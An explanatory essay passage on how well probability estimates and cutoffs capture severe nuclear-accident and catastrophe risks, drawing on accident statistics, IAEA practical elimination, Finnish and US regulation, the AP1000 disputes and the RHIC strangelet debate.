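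Wheatley and colleagues report that some specialists also say many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. Such an assessment doesn't cover tsunamis, so a tsunami cannot prove it wrong, but nobody should present its result as the plant's total risk either. The AP1000 figure that Raju used included outside hazards, yet Westinghouse's more recent estimate of 2.2 in a million is about four times as high.

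### How much can 20,000 reactor-years show?

The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* puts the industry's experience at over 20,000 reactor-years. With no additions to Raju's list since 2011, the rate falls to one accident per 2,500 reactor-years if Fukushima counts as three accidents, or one per 3,300 if it counts as one.

A confidence interval shows how loosely such a small number of accidents fixes the true rate. If accidents strike independently at a constant rate, and m is that rate multiplied by the reactor-years, then:

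chance of exactly k accidents = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as occurred is 2.5 percent. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 2.5 percent. For six accidents, m lies between 2.2 and 13.1, and dividing these limits by 20,000 gives the interval in the first row.

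| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 9,100 to 1 in 1,500 |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| The same, Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |

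The intervals that count Fukushima three times are too narrow, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The other two rows are more reliable.

The three best-known accidents alone rule out an average rate of one in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in 760,000. An average of one in 100,000 is also very hard to defend, since the chance would be about one in 870. But at one in 10,000, three or more accidents would occur about 32 percent of the time, and six or more about 1.7 percent. The record therefore contradicts a rate of one in 10,000 only if enough less famous accidents, such as Greifswald, belong in the count.

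The *Reactor Safety Study* fits the record better than its critics might expect. Water-cooled reactors of the general kind it studied have had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Greifswald and Fukushima. Under its draft estimate of one in 17,000, the chance of three or more would be about 12 percent.

These calculations treat the rate as constant, but it has probably fallen. By Raju's figures, five of his six events happened in the first 5,100 reactor-years, and only Fukushima has happened in the roughly 15,000 since. If the rate were constant, the chance of at least five of the six coming that early would be about 1 in 200, although choosing the dividing line after seeing the dates exaggerates the contrast. At Cochran's rate, about four more accidents would also have been expected since 2011.

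Rose and Sweeting (2016) nevertheless found little or no sign of learning from past accidents. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could occur within a decade. At that rate, there was about a one-in-three chance of a decade without any, so the absence of core melts since then is only weak evidence against their estimate. Wheatley and his colleagues found that costly events became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the largest losses still dominated the total.

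If only the last 15,000 reactor-years are relevant to today's plants, the evidence is one event, and the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from one in 590,000 to one in 2,700 per reactor-year. That interval includes both the NRC's goal of one in 10,000 and rates dozens of times lower.

New designs have even less of a record. Confirming the EPR's figure at 95 percent confidence from operation alone would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without core damage. Raju notes that the *Reactor Safety Study* called it significant that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a meltdown. Even if meltdowns happened once in 1,000 reactor-years on average, there would have been an 82 percent chance of seeing none in that time. As a warning, he cites Boeing's prediction that batteries on its new 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000. One aircraft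 part is weak evidence about reactors, but the example shows that a detailed calculation for a new design can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

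## What did regulators require after Fukushima for accidents beyond the design basis?

If a calculated accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, it is a weak reason for leaving a severe accident out of a reactor's design. French and German safety advisers proposed another approach in 1993, while drawing up common principles for the reactor that became the EPR. They wanted designers to limit the damage from most core meltdowns, so that people nearby would need protection only in a small area and for a short time. Designers would have to "practically eliminate" any meltdown that could cause a large early release of radioactive material.

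The IAEA used the term in a 2004 guide to containment design and included it in its 2012 requirements for new nuclear plants. It revised those requirements in 2016 to take account of Fukushima. *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 IAEA guide (SSG-88), explains how designers can meet them. IAEA standards do not bind national governments, but most of its members draw on them for their own rules.

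### Accidents to withstand and accidents to rule out

Design extension conditions are accidents worse than the design basis that the design must still address. In some, the fuel stays largely intact, such as when a plant loses both its outside electricity and its emergency generators, or when the control rods fail to stop the reactor. In others, the core melts. New plants typically aim for a core damage frequency below one in 100,000 a year. Designers who reach that figure must still assume a meltdown and show that the containment would survive it, whereas US applicants in the 1970s could ignore meltdowns.

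For accidents beyond the design basis, designers may use realistic estimates instead of the pessimistic ones required for design-basis accidents, and some of the equipment can belong to a lower safety class. These concessions make the requirement cheaper to meet, but they also leave less margin for error, even though engineers understand a melting core much less well than a broken pipe.

Practical elimination applies only to meltdowns that would break or bypass the containment, after which no practicable equipment could hold back the radioactive material. The IAEA wants designers to rule out early releases, which would reach people before they could shelter or leave, and large releases, where temporary measures in a limited area would not be enough to protect people. It lets each country decide how much radioactive material counts as a large release.

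### How designers make the case

Analysts first list every accident sequence that could cause such a release. To find them, they start from something that could break the containment, such as an explosion, and ask which accidents might produce it. They also follow each possible meltdown forward to see what it would do to the containment. The search has to cover refuelling, when the containment may be open, and the pools that hold spent fuel.

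Analysts then group the sequences into five types. The last column of the table gives safeguards that the IAEA suggests.

| Type of sequence | Example | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden core damage that also breaks the containment | The reactor vessel bursts | Tough steel, careful manufacture, regular inspection |
| Early containment failure during a meltdown | Molten fuel sprays out of the vessel under high pressure | Valves that lower the pressure first |
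| Late containment failure | Molten fuel eats through the concrete floor | A "core catcher" that holds and cools the fuel |
| Containment bypass | Coolant escapes through a broken pipe that leads outside | Stronger pipes and automatic shut-off valves |
| Severe damage to stored fuel | A spent fuel pool loses its water | Strong pool walls and back-up water supplies |

For each type, designers choose safeguards and check that they would work in the heat, pressure and radiation of an accident. They must also look for drawbacks, such as a valve that might open by mistake. The safeguards should rely on few operator actions, and where operators must act, designers have to show that staff would have the information, access and time they need. If a safeguard needs electricity or cooling water, the supply must be as reliable as the safeguard itself.

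A remedy for one type of accident can make another more likely. Water cools molten fuel, but fuel that drops into water can set off a steam explosion. The IAEA prefers designs that keep molten fuel and water apart. Some boiling water reactors instead let the fuel fall into a pool below the vessel, and their designers must show from the physics that an explosion could not break the containment.

In the final step, designers should prove, if they can, that the sequence is physically impossible, without relying on moving equipment or operators. A pressurized heavy water reactor, for example, holds its fuel in many separate tubes, which would fail and release the pressure before much of the core could melt, so molten fuel could not spray out under high pressure. Most other water-cooled reactors keep the fuel in one thick vessel and need valves to lower the pressure. Because valves can fail, the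 designers must show "with a high level of confidence" that the sequence is extremely unlikely. Most cases require this second kind of proof, because the IAEA accepts physical impossibility only in very specific circumstances.

### Keeping hydrogen from exploding

Hydrogen explosions are a good example because much of the argument rests on quantities that a reviewer can check. When fuel overheats, the zirconium metal around it reacts with steam:

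Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts produces about 44 grams of hydrogen, so 20 tonnes would produce about 880 kilograms. In a large containment with 70,000 cubic metres of air at room temperature and normal pressure, that hydrogen would make up about 13 percent of the gas. Hydrogen can burn in air above about 4 percent, and US rules for new reactors require an average below 10 percent to prevent a violent explosion. To meet that limit, the plant would have to remove about 260 kilograms of hydrogen.

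Large containments usually have recombiners, which use a catalyst to turn hydrogen and oxygen into water without needing power. Designers compare how fast the recombiners work with how fast the core could produce hydrogen. Boiling water reactors have small containments. In one of only 10,000 cubic metres, the same 880 kilograms of hydrogen would make up about half the gas, far too much to dilute. Operators therefore fill these containments with nitrogen, so the hydrogen has no oxygen to burn with.

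Hydrogen can collect under a ceiling at a dangerous concentration even when the average is low, so the IAEA also expects analysis and tests of how the gases mix. Steam dilutes the hydrogen and makes an explosion less likely, but the risk rises again if cooling condenses the steam. Molten fuel can also produce carbon monoxide, another explosive gas, when it breaks down concrete. Designers can reduce the amount of carbon monoxide by using concrete with little limestone.

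The nitrogen protects a reactor only while it fills the containment, and operators put it there for power operation. A complete case must therefore also cover periods when the reactor is not at power, as well as hydrogen leaks from the containment. The containments at Fukushima held nitrogen, but hydrogen escaped into the surrounding buildings and exploded there.

### What a low probability cannot settle

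The IAEA lets designers use probability in these arguments but restricts it in three ways. Designers who meet a probability target must still analyse the engineering and consider any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable. They cannot leave out a listed phenomenon just because it seems improbable. If the designer or regulator has set a target for large or early releases, the combined frequency of all the sequences must stay below it.

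The last rule guards against small risks adding up. Finland's target for large releases, for example, is 5 in 10 million a year. Six sequences with a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year each would pass separately but together exceed the target. However, the IAEA sets no target of its own, so where neither the designer nor the regulator has one, there is nothing to compare the total with.

For natural hazards, the IAEA goes further and lets designers proceed without a frequency estimate. If they cannot say with enough confidence how often a flood of a given height occurs, they should add "an adequate margin" to the height in the design basis and check that the plant would cope. This avoids false precision, but the result depends on the margin, for which the IAEA gives no figure. In 2009, Fukushima's owner estimated the highest tsunami at 6.1 metres. A margin of 50 percent would have raised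 that to about 9.2 metres, still below the level of the site. The actual tsunami was about 14 metres high.

Portable pumps and generators depend less on correctly predicting the accident. Since Fukushima, the IAEA's requirements include connection points for this equipment, so that staff can restore electricity, containment cooling and water in the fuel pools. Operators should plan for a disaster that strikes every reactor on the site at once and consider storing the equipment some distance away. They also have to show that staff could connect it in time, even if roads are damaged.

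### Finland and the European Union

Finland's national rules apply the ban on relying on a probability alone. Niemelä, Marjamäki and Lahtinen (2018), who work at the Finnish nuclear regulator, explain in *Practical Elimination* that an operator cannot base practical elimination solely on a "cut-off probabilistic value". The operator must take all practicable measures to reduce the risk, even if the event seems extremely improbable.

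Finland nevertheless sets numerical limits through a government decree, which requires the possibility of releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived contaminant, to be "extremely small". The regulator defines this as a mean frequency below 5 in 10 million a year. Accidents in which the containment fails early must also account for only a small part of core damage frequency. Niemelä and colleagues report how the country's reactors compared with these targets in 2018, before Olkiluoto 3 began operating.

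| Target | Reactors that met it | Reactors that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage below 1 in 100,000 a year | Olkiluoto 1 and 3 | Loviisa 1 and 2, Olkiluoto 2 |
| Large release below 5 in 10 million a year | Olkiluoto 3 | All four older reactors |
| Early releases a small share of core damage | Loviisa 1 and 2, Olkiluoto 3 | Olkiluoto 1 and 2 |

None of Finland's four older reactors met the target for large releases, yet all four kept running. In 2018 the government exempted plants first licensed before 1990 from the decree's release limits, except where applying them would be justified. The older plants must still make practicable improvements, and so must Olkiluoto 3, although it meets every target.

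Loviisa is an example of what that work can achieve. In the 1990s its owner, Fortum, planned to keep a molten core inside the reactor vessel by flooding the space around the vessel. A probabilistic risk assessment then revealed accidents in which the water would escape outside the containment, leaving none to flood the space. Nearly all of these would have ended in a very large release. Fortum added leak detectors, automatic shut-off valves and an extra water tank, among other changes. It estimated that the core damage frequency from leaks into the steam generators fell from 160 to 0.9 in a million per year.

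Probability was more useful here for finding weaknesses than for showing that an accident was too rare to matter. The improvements began long before Finland wrote practical elimination into its guides. Niemelä and colleagues say the practice was called "continuous development of safety" in the 1990s, so the newer term may not have changed Finnish engineering much.

In 2013, the association of western European regulators agreed with Finland that a designer could not claim practical elimination just by meeting a general probability cutoff. It set out its expectations for new plants more fully in a 2019 report. The European Union's 2014 nuclear safety directive made the underlying aim of avoiding early and large releases part of EU law, without setting a frequency. Plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014 must have this objective. For older plants, it must serve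 as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements.

### What the US rule left out

The NRC concentrated on coping with a disaster after it happens. Its 2019 rule on beyond-design-basis events, 10 CFR 50.155, requires operators to assume that an extreme natural event has cut off all alternating-current power and the plant's normal source of cooling water. They must have plans and equipment to keep the core, containment and fuel pool cool. Because the event is assumed, nobody has to estimate how often it would happen.

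The NRC's final rule is weak in how it protects the equipment meant for accidents beyond the design basis. After Fukushima, the agency asked operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and many of the results exceeded the original design basis. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required the plans and equipment to cope with the recalculated hazards, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. Under the final rule, operators need only protect the equipment against natural events as severe as those in the original design basis.

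A flood high enough to disable a plant's permanent pumps could disable its portable ones too, although the industry also keeps spare equipment at depots in Memphis and Phoenix, so a single flood would not destroy everything. The Commission's majority preferred to address the recalculated hazards plant by plant. That is reasonable if the agency follows through, but it gives the public no general standard to hold an operator to. The Commission had earlier dropped a proposal to require guidelines for managing an accident after the core has melted, leaving them as a voluntary commitment by operators.

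### Is "extremely unlikely" a cutoff in words?

Practical elimination arguably brings back the old cutoff under another name. A designer who cannot prove that an accident is impossible has to persuade a reviewer that it is unlikely enough, and the reviewer must choose a cutoff. Finland set its cutoff at 5 in 10 million. For a burst reactor vessel, the IAEA wants the likelihood to be so low that designers can exclude the event from consideration, and it notes that some countries call this "incredibility of failure", the British term. For a long loss of containment cooling, it lets designers use a probabilistic assessment to show that a large release is very unlikely.

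"High confidence" requires a second threshold, but the IAEA does not say how confident a designer must be. Suppose an analyst's median estimate for an accident is one in 10 million a year, but there is a 5 percent chance that the true frequency is above one in 100,000. One reviewer might accept the median, and another might insist on the upper figure, which is 100 times higher.

The case against treating the two methods as equivalent is that they require different work from engineers. An analyst using DOE's aircraft cutoff stops once the frequency is low enough, without assessing what a crash would do. Under practical elimination, a sequence is on the list because it could cause a disaster, and a low frequency does not remove it. Designers must explain what would prevent it and add any safeguard that is reasonably practicable. Governments must still prepare for an emergency, so nobody treats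 the remaining chance as zero.

On balance, practical elimination is more than a probability cutoff expressed in words, because it changes what gets built. Loviisa's owner would have had less reason to add shut-off valves if a low probability had been enough. But safety improvements have to stop at some point, which depends on what counts as "reasonably practicable" as well as on what counts as "extremely unlikely". A government can therefore relax the requirement without changing a probability threshold, by expecting operators to spend less.

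### The push for lighter rules

Since 2025 the US and British governments have both tried to make nuclear regulation less demanding. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the order called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations over 18 months and led to more than 25 sets of new rules.

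The complaint about other energy sources has some merit. If excessive caution about reactors keeps coal plants running, air pollution may kill more people than the caution saves. That is a reason to compare the risks of both, but not to leave remote accidents out of the comparison.

The 18 months ended in November 2026 with the work unfinished. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's president said in *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* that the agency had nearly finished proposing the rules. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final only in October. It lets applicants use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tried out, although they must still meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A week later the agency finalized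 faster hearings for contested licences, and in November it announced a rule to focus its independent safety advisers on new or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The proposal with the most bearing on severe accidents is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, announced on 1 July 2026. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, in Nuclear News, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that it removes "unnecessary conservatism". The proposal affects the definitions of licensing basis events, the accidents that an applicant must analyse to get a licence, so it could change which accidents designers have to consider.

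It would also raise the threshold for design changes after construction starts, according to Power Magazine. Late changes are expensive, and the IAEA also wants designers to settle safety features early. But Finland expects the owner of a plant under construction to be ready to change the design, and a higher threshold would make it harder to act on a hazard found during construction.

The NRC separately proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules. Nieh said in ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* that the agency wanted to avoid "an expectation that's open ended". The change concerns radiation doses, but Finland's duty to keep improving a plant that already meets its targets is open-ended in the same way. A plant owner can plan more easily around a fixed number, but once the plant meets that number, the owner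 has no duty to install even a cheap safeguard.

Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner and show that the plant would keep its fuel cool or contained, however unlikely the crash. In December 2025 the agency proposed expiry dates for several regulations it considered obsolete, and ANS's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* highlights the aircraft rule among them. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules that it said would address "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that these rules would let owners dramatically weaken their defences against attacks that could cause a meltdown.

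Longstreth and colleagues, who favour nuclear expansion, warn of a "real risk of overcorrection". They think sweeping changes could slow the NRC down while its staff adapt, and nuclear power could lose the public confidence it needs. They recommend narrower reforms. One of these, a tighter focus for the safety advisers, is close to what the NRC announced in November.

Britain's dispute over whether to replace the "gross disproportion" test is about how much operators should spend on safety. If a safeguard would prevent £1 million of expected harm, an operator might have to spend several million on it under gross disproportion, but only up to about £1 million under a simple test of proportion. The same safeguard could be reasonably practicable under one test but not the other, even though the accident's probability is the same. Wildlife groups have also criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce,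 but mostly for its proposals on protected habitats, which have little to do with reactor accidents.

US law may push further in the same direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to regulate in an "efficient" manner, and Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, expect courts to read this as requiring cost-benefit analysis. They think this conflicts with safety margins and with defence in depth, which means providing several layers of protection in case one fails. Extra layers often cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent, so an agency that must be efficient may struggle to justify them.

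A cost-benefit test would also make the decision depend on the estimated probability again. Suppose a core catcher costs $100 million and would prevent an accident costing $200 billion. If the accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the core catcher saves $12 million on average over 60 years and fails the test. If the chance is one in 100,000, it saves $120 million and passes. Estimates of the probability of severe accidents can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

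Joslin and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of risk assessment are inadequate for advanced reactors, which have little operating experience. One of their suggestions is to start by assuming that the worst accident will happen, with every safety system and the emergency response failing together. If a design's benefits still exceed its costs, analysts don't need to estimate probabilities. Otherwise, they would introduce probabilities step by step, while still assuming that any part they lack data for will fail. This approach requires analysts to admit what they don't know, but few large reactors would pass the first stage, so for most of them the decision would still depend on estimated probabilities.

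## Can a cutoff deal with scenarios nobody can quantify?

An analyst can compare an accident with a cutoff only after somebody has thought of the accident and estimated its probability. Engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about whether a risk model includes every important scenario. 2017 guidance from the NRC distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those nobody has recognized. A plant's owner may know, for instance, that its model leaves out accidents during shutdown, or fires started by an earthquake. Analysts also leave out some causes, such as ageing equipment or a company's management style, because they have no agreed way to model them.

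Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, defends the method but lists several things it handles badly or not at all, including operators who make an accident worse, faulty software, manufacturing mistakes, and a poor safety culture. No risk model would have contained a frequency for TEPCO's decision in 2008 to keep its old assumption about tsunami height.

Some of the missing causes, such as the Nuclear Energy Agency's examples of wars and pandemics, are not rare. Risk models include some events with a chance of less than one in 10 million a year, and a war that comes once in 100 years is more than 100,000 times as frequent as those. If such a war had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a meltdown at a particular plant, it would add one in a million a year, the usual US cutoff for a single hazard, to the plant's core damage frequency. Russian troops seized the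 Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and the plant has lost all outside power several times since.

Risk models also generally leave out sabotage, which regulators handle through separate security rules. An attacker can wait until a plant is at its weakest and deliberately disable several back-ups, so failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to the odds of failure in an attack. Separate rules are sensible, but they mean that a plant's total core damage frequency covers only accidents.

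### Two disputes over the AP1000

Downer and Ramana argue that the numbers for the accidents in the model are also much less certain than they look. Their main example is Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which the NRC approved in 2005 and again, after design changes, in 2011. Westinghouse estimated the reactor's core damage frequency at 4.2 in 10 million per year and its large release frequency at 3.7 in 100 million per year.

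Those figures depend partly on an unusual cooling system. If normal cooling fails, valves open and water runs from a tank in the roof onto the steel containment vessel. The hot steel warms the air around it, which rises out through an opening at the top of the enclosing concrete building and draws in cool air through openings in the sides. In good conditions this works for three days without outside electricity.

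Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive who became a whistleblower, objected to the openings. In most plants the outer building is a last barrier against leaks, but at an AP1000 any radioactive gas that escaped through the steel would flow straight outdoors. He also expected moisture to collect against the steel where inspectors could hardly reach. Westinghouse replied that the steel was unusually thick and that regular inspections would find corrosion long before it became dangerous. The NRC agreed that the inspections would be adequate. Gundersen pointed out that inspections at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania had missed corrosion until 2009, when it had already gone all the way through the containment's metal.

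The other critic was John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since its creation. He was concerned about the concrete building, which Westinghouse planned to assemble from factory-made modules of steel and concrete. About 60 percent of the wall would consist of a lighter module with more widely spaced steel ties. Westinghouse and the NRC had agreed to test the modules under the American Concrete Institute's code. The lighter module proved too brittle in a test that pushed across the wall. Westinghouse lacked the facilities for another test, which pushes along the wall, and used computer simulations instead. Ma filed a formal objection, which the NRC had to answer.

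| NRC's answer | Ma's reply |
|---|---|
| The code's authors did not have this new kind of module in mind | A new design calls for more caution |
| Earthquakes mainly push along the wall, so strength across it matters less | The building is round, so an earthquake pushes both ways at once |
| Simulations with cautious assumptions can replace the missing test | The software suits regular structures, and nobody can tell which assumptions are cautious without the test |
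| The code is not mandatory | Accepting less would set a lower standard for a more important building |

The NRC conceded that the changes Ma wanted would make the building more robust, but it said it could not insist on them without evidence of a hazard. Downer and Ramana conclude that officials closed both disputes without establishing who was right, because the evidence could not show it. That is fair for Gundersen's objection, which depends on how carefully people will inspect steel over several decades, but less convincing for Ma's, because a larger test rig could have answered part of it. The NRC therefore accepted weaker evidence than it could have had.

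The two disputes show that experts disagreed about judgments on wall strength, software and inspections that the AP1000's estimated core damage frequency depends on. They don't show that the reactor is dangerous, or how far the estimate would change if the critics were right.

### Why a reactor's reliability is hard to know

Engineers usually learn how reliable a machine is by running many copies and counting the failures. Downer and Ramana argue that nobody can do this for severe reactor accidents, because regulators must approve a design before it operates, and no design will ever run long enough to confirm a rate of one in a million. Engineers instead test the parts and use a model of how they work together. If the model is slightly wrong, an estimate of one failure in 100 years may still be roughly right, but the same error could easily make an estimate of one in 2 million badly wrong.

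Bridges and aircraft also depend on models, but Downer and Ramana think reactors are different because they combine extreme reliability targets with great complexity, high temperatures and pressures, and decades of operation under conditions that nobody can fully predict. A claim about a reactor's reliability is partly a claim about how confident the experts are. It would make almost no sense for an expert to be 99.9999999 percent certain that a reactor would not fail but only 80 percent certain of that figure, because the figure should already include the doubt.

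They also argue that reactors are probably unreliable for the same reason. An engineer who does not understand a reactor well enough to predict its failures may not understand it well enough to prevent them, whereas a weather forecaster's ignorance does not make rain more likely. This argument is plausible for failures that nobody foresaw, but it is too strong as a general rule, because an engineer can make a wall twice as thick without knowing its exact strength. The uncertainty is a better reason to distrust a very low estimate than to believe a high one. The accident record is better evidence for a high estimate, and it rules out an average rate of one in a million for past reactors.

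### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this kind of doubt into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. But the argument is either sound or flawed, and the catastrophe could happen in either case, so the true probability is the sum of two parts:

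P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so halving the report's estimate would barely change the total.

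The formula matters only when the stated probability is very low. If a report puts the risk at 10 percent, the same allowance for error lowers it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. When the stated risk is very low, the correction usually raises it. A flawed argument could have overstated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

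As evidence of how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also note that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These figures are a rough guide to how often a safety report in physics or engineering is flawed. The first range is too low as a measure of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. However, a paper with a serious flaw can still reach the right conclusion.

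A risk estimate may be wrong because of a flaw in the calculations, the model, or the theory behind the model. In 1954 American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. More cautious inputs would not have fixed his estimate, because his theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

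The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. The table varies only this number, keeping the stated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Anyone who wants to show that a hazard is below a cutoff therefore has to consider how frequent it could be if the main argument is wrong. Switzerland's nuclear cutoff is one in a billion a year. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a hazard can meet that cutoff only if its frequency would still be below about one in a million a year with the argument wrong. It may be possible to show this for a meteorite strike, because craters and historical records limit the plausible frequency whatever mistakes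 an analyst makes, but it is much harder for a new machine with no history.

One objection is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with disaster, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. They accept that their argument could be flawed, but even someone who thought it had only a 10 percent chance of being right would have to raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

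A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from flaws. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. But a shared fault can undo most of this gain, as with back-up devices at a reactor, because two safety arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

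The clearest test of these ideas came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, set out four conditions for a disaster involving strange matter. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would need a negative charge to attract ordinary nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The physicists considered each condition unlikely and relied mainly on these theoretical arguments.

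They also used the Moon's survival as evidence. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on its surface for billions of years. From this they derived upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years, ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 depending on their assumptions about how strangelets form and behave. A separate group, led by Alvaro de Rujula of the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to derive a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

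Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that these bounds were not nearly low enough to be reassuring. He multiplied each one by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

2/100,000,000 × 6 billion = 120 deaths

1/100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000 deaths

Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the bound by the global population is how one calculates an expected number of deaths, though De Rujula called it "absurd". The physicists who studied the Moon had said in an earlier version of their review that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized the remark, they withdrew it and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had by then approved the experiment, based partly on the original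 version.

The Moon's survival also does little to rule out a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster from a ten-year run of RHIC. On the most cautious assumptions, the Moon's exposure to cosmic rays was equivalent to about 100,000 such runs. At that level of risk, it should have suffered one disaster on average, but there would still have been a 37 percent chance of none.

Kent used British policy on radioactive waste to find an acceptable level of risk. The authorities wanted operators to keep reducing any risk above one in a million a year, typically from events that would kill about five people. An event that would kill 6 billion would cause the same expected number of deaths at a probability of about one in a quadrillion a year. A proportional societal limit gives a similar figure for human extinction. Some officials preferred to compare the collider with the chance of extinction by asteroid,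 roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everybody dies eventually.

Kent stressed that his figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. A bound shows only how large the risk could be without contradicting the evidence, and the true risk may well be zero. He treated each bound as if it were the risk, which is reasonable only for someone with no other evidence. Jaffe and colleagues also had theoretical arguments. They replied to critics of the Moon evidence that the odd assumptions needed to undermine it would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. But Kent noted that the bounds were not independent of the theory, since physicists needed theoretical assumptions to derive them.

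Two other physicists, Glashow and Wilson, who worked for neither laboratory's panel, also defended RHIC's safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) suggests that a delay at RHIC might have benefited CERN, which would make the approval from CERN's group more credible. But CERN was planning a similar experiment, so it also had a reason to want a favourable answer. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent proposed giving one group the job of looking for flaws in the safety case. He considered even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the whole planet was at stake.

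### A flaw, and a better argument

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival would be poor evidence of safety even if such disasters were common in the universe. They corrected for this by using the age at which planets form and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed the flaw, which supports Ord and colleagues' warning, but correcting it did not reveal any danger.

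Their formula also shows why the length of an argument matters. The CERN group's analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one. That is more than 100,000 times the group's bound on the risk of disaster, although many errors would not affect the conclusion.

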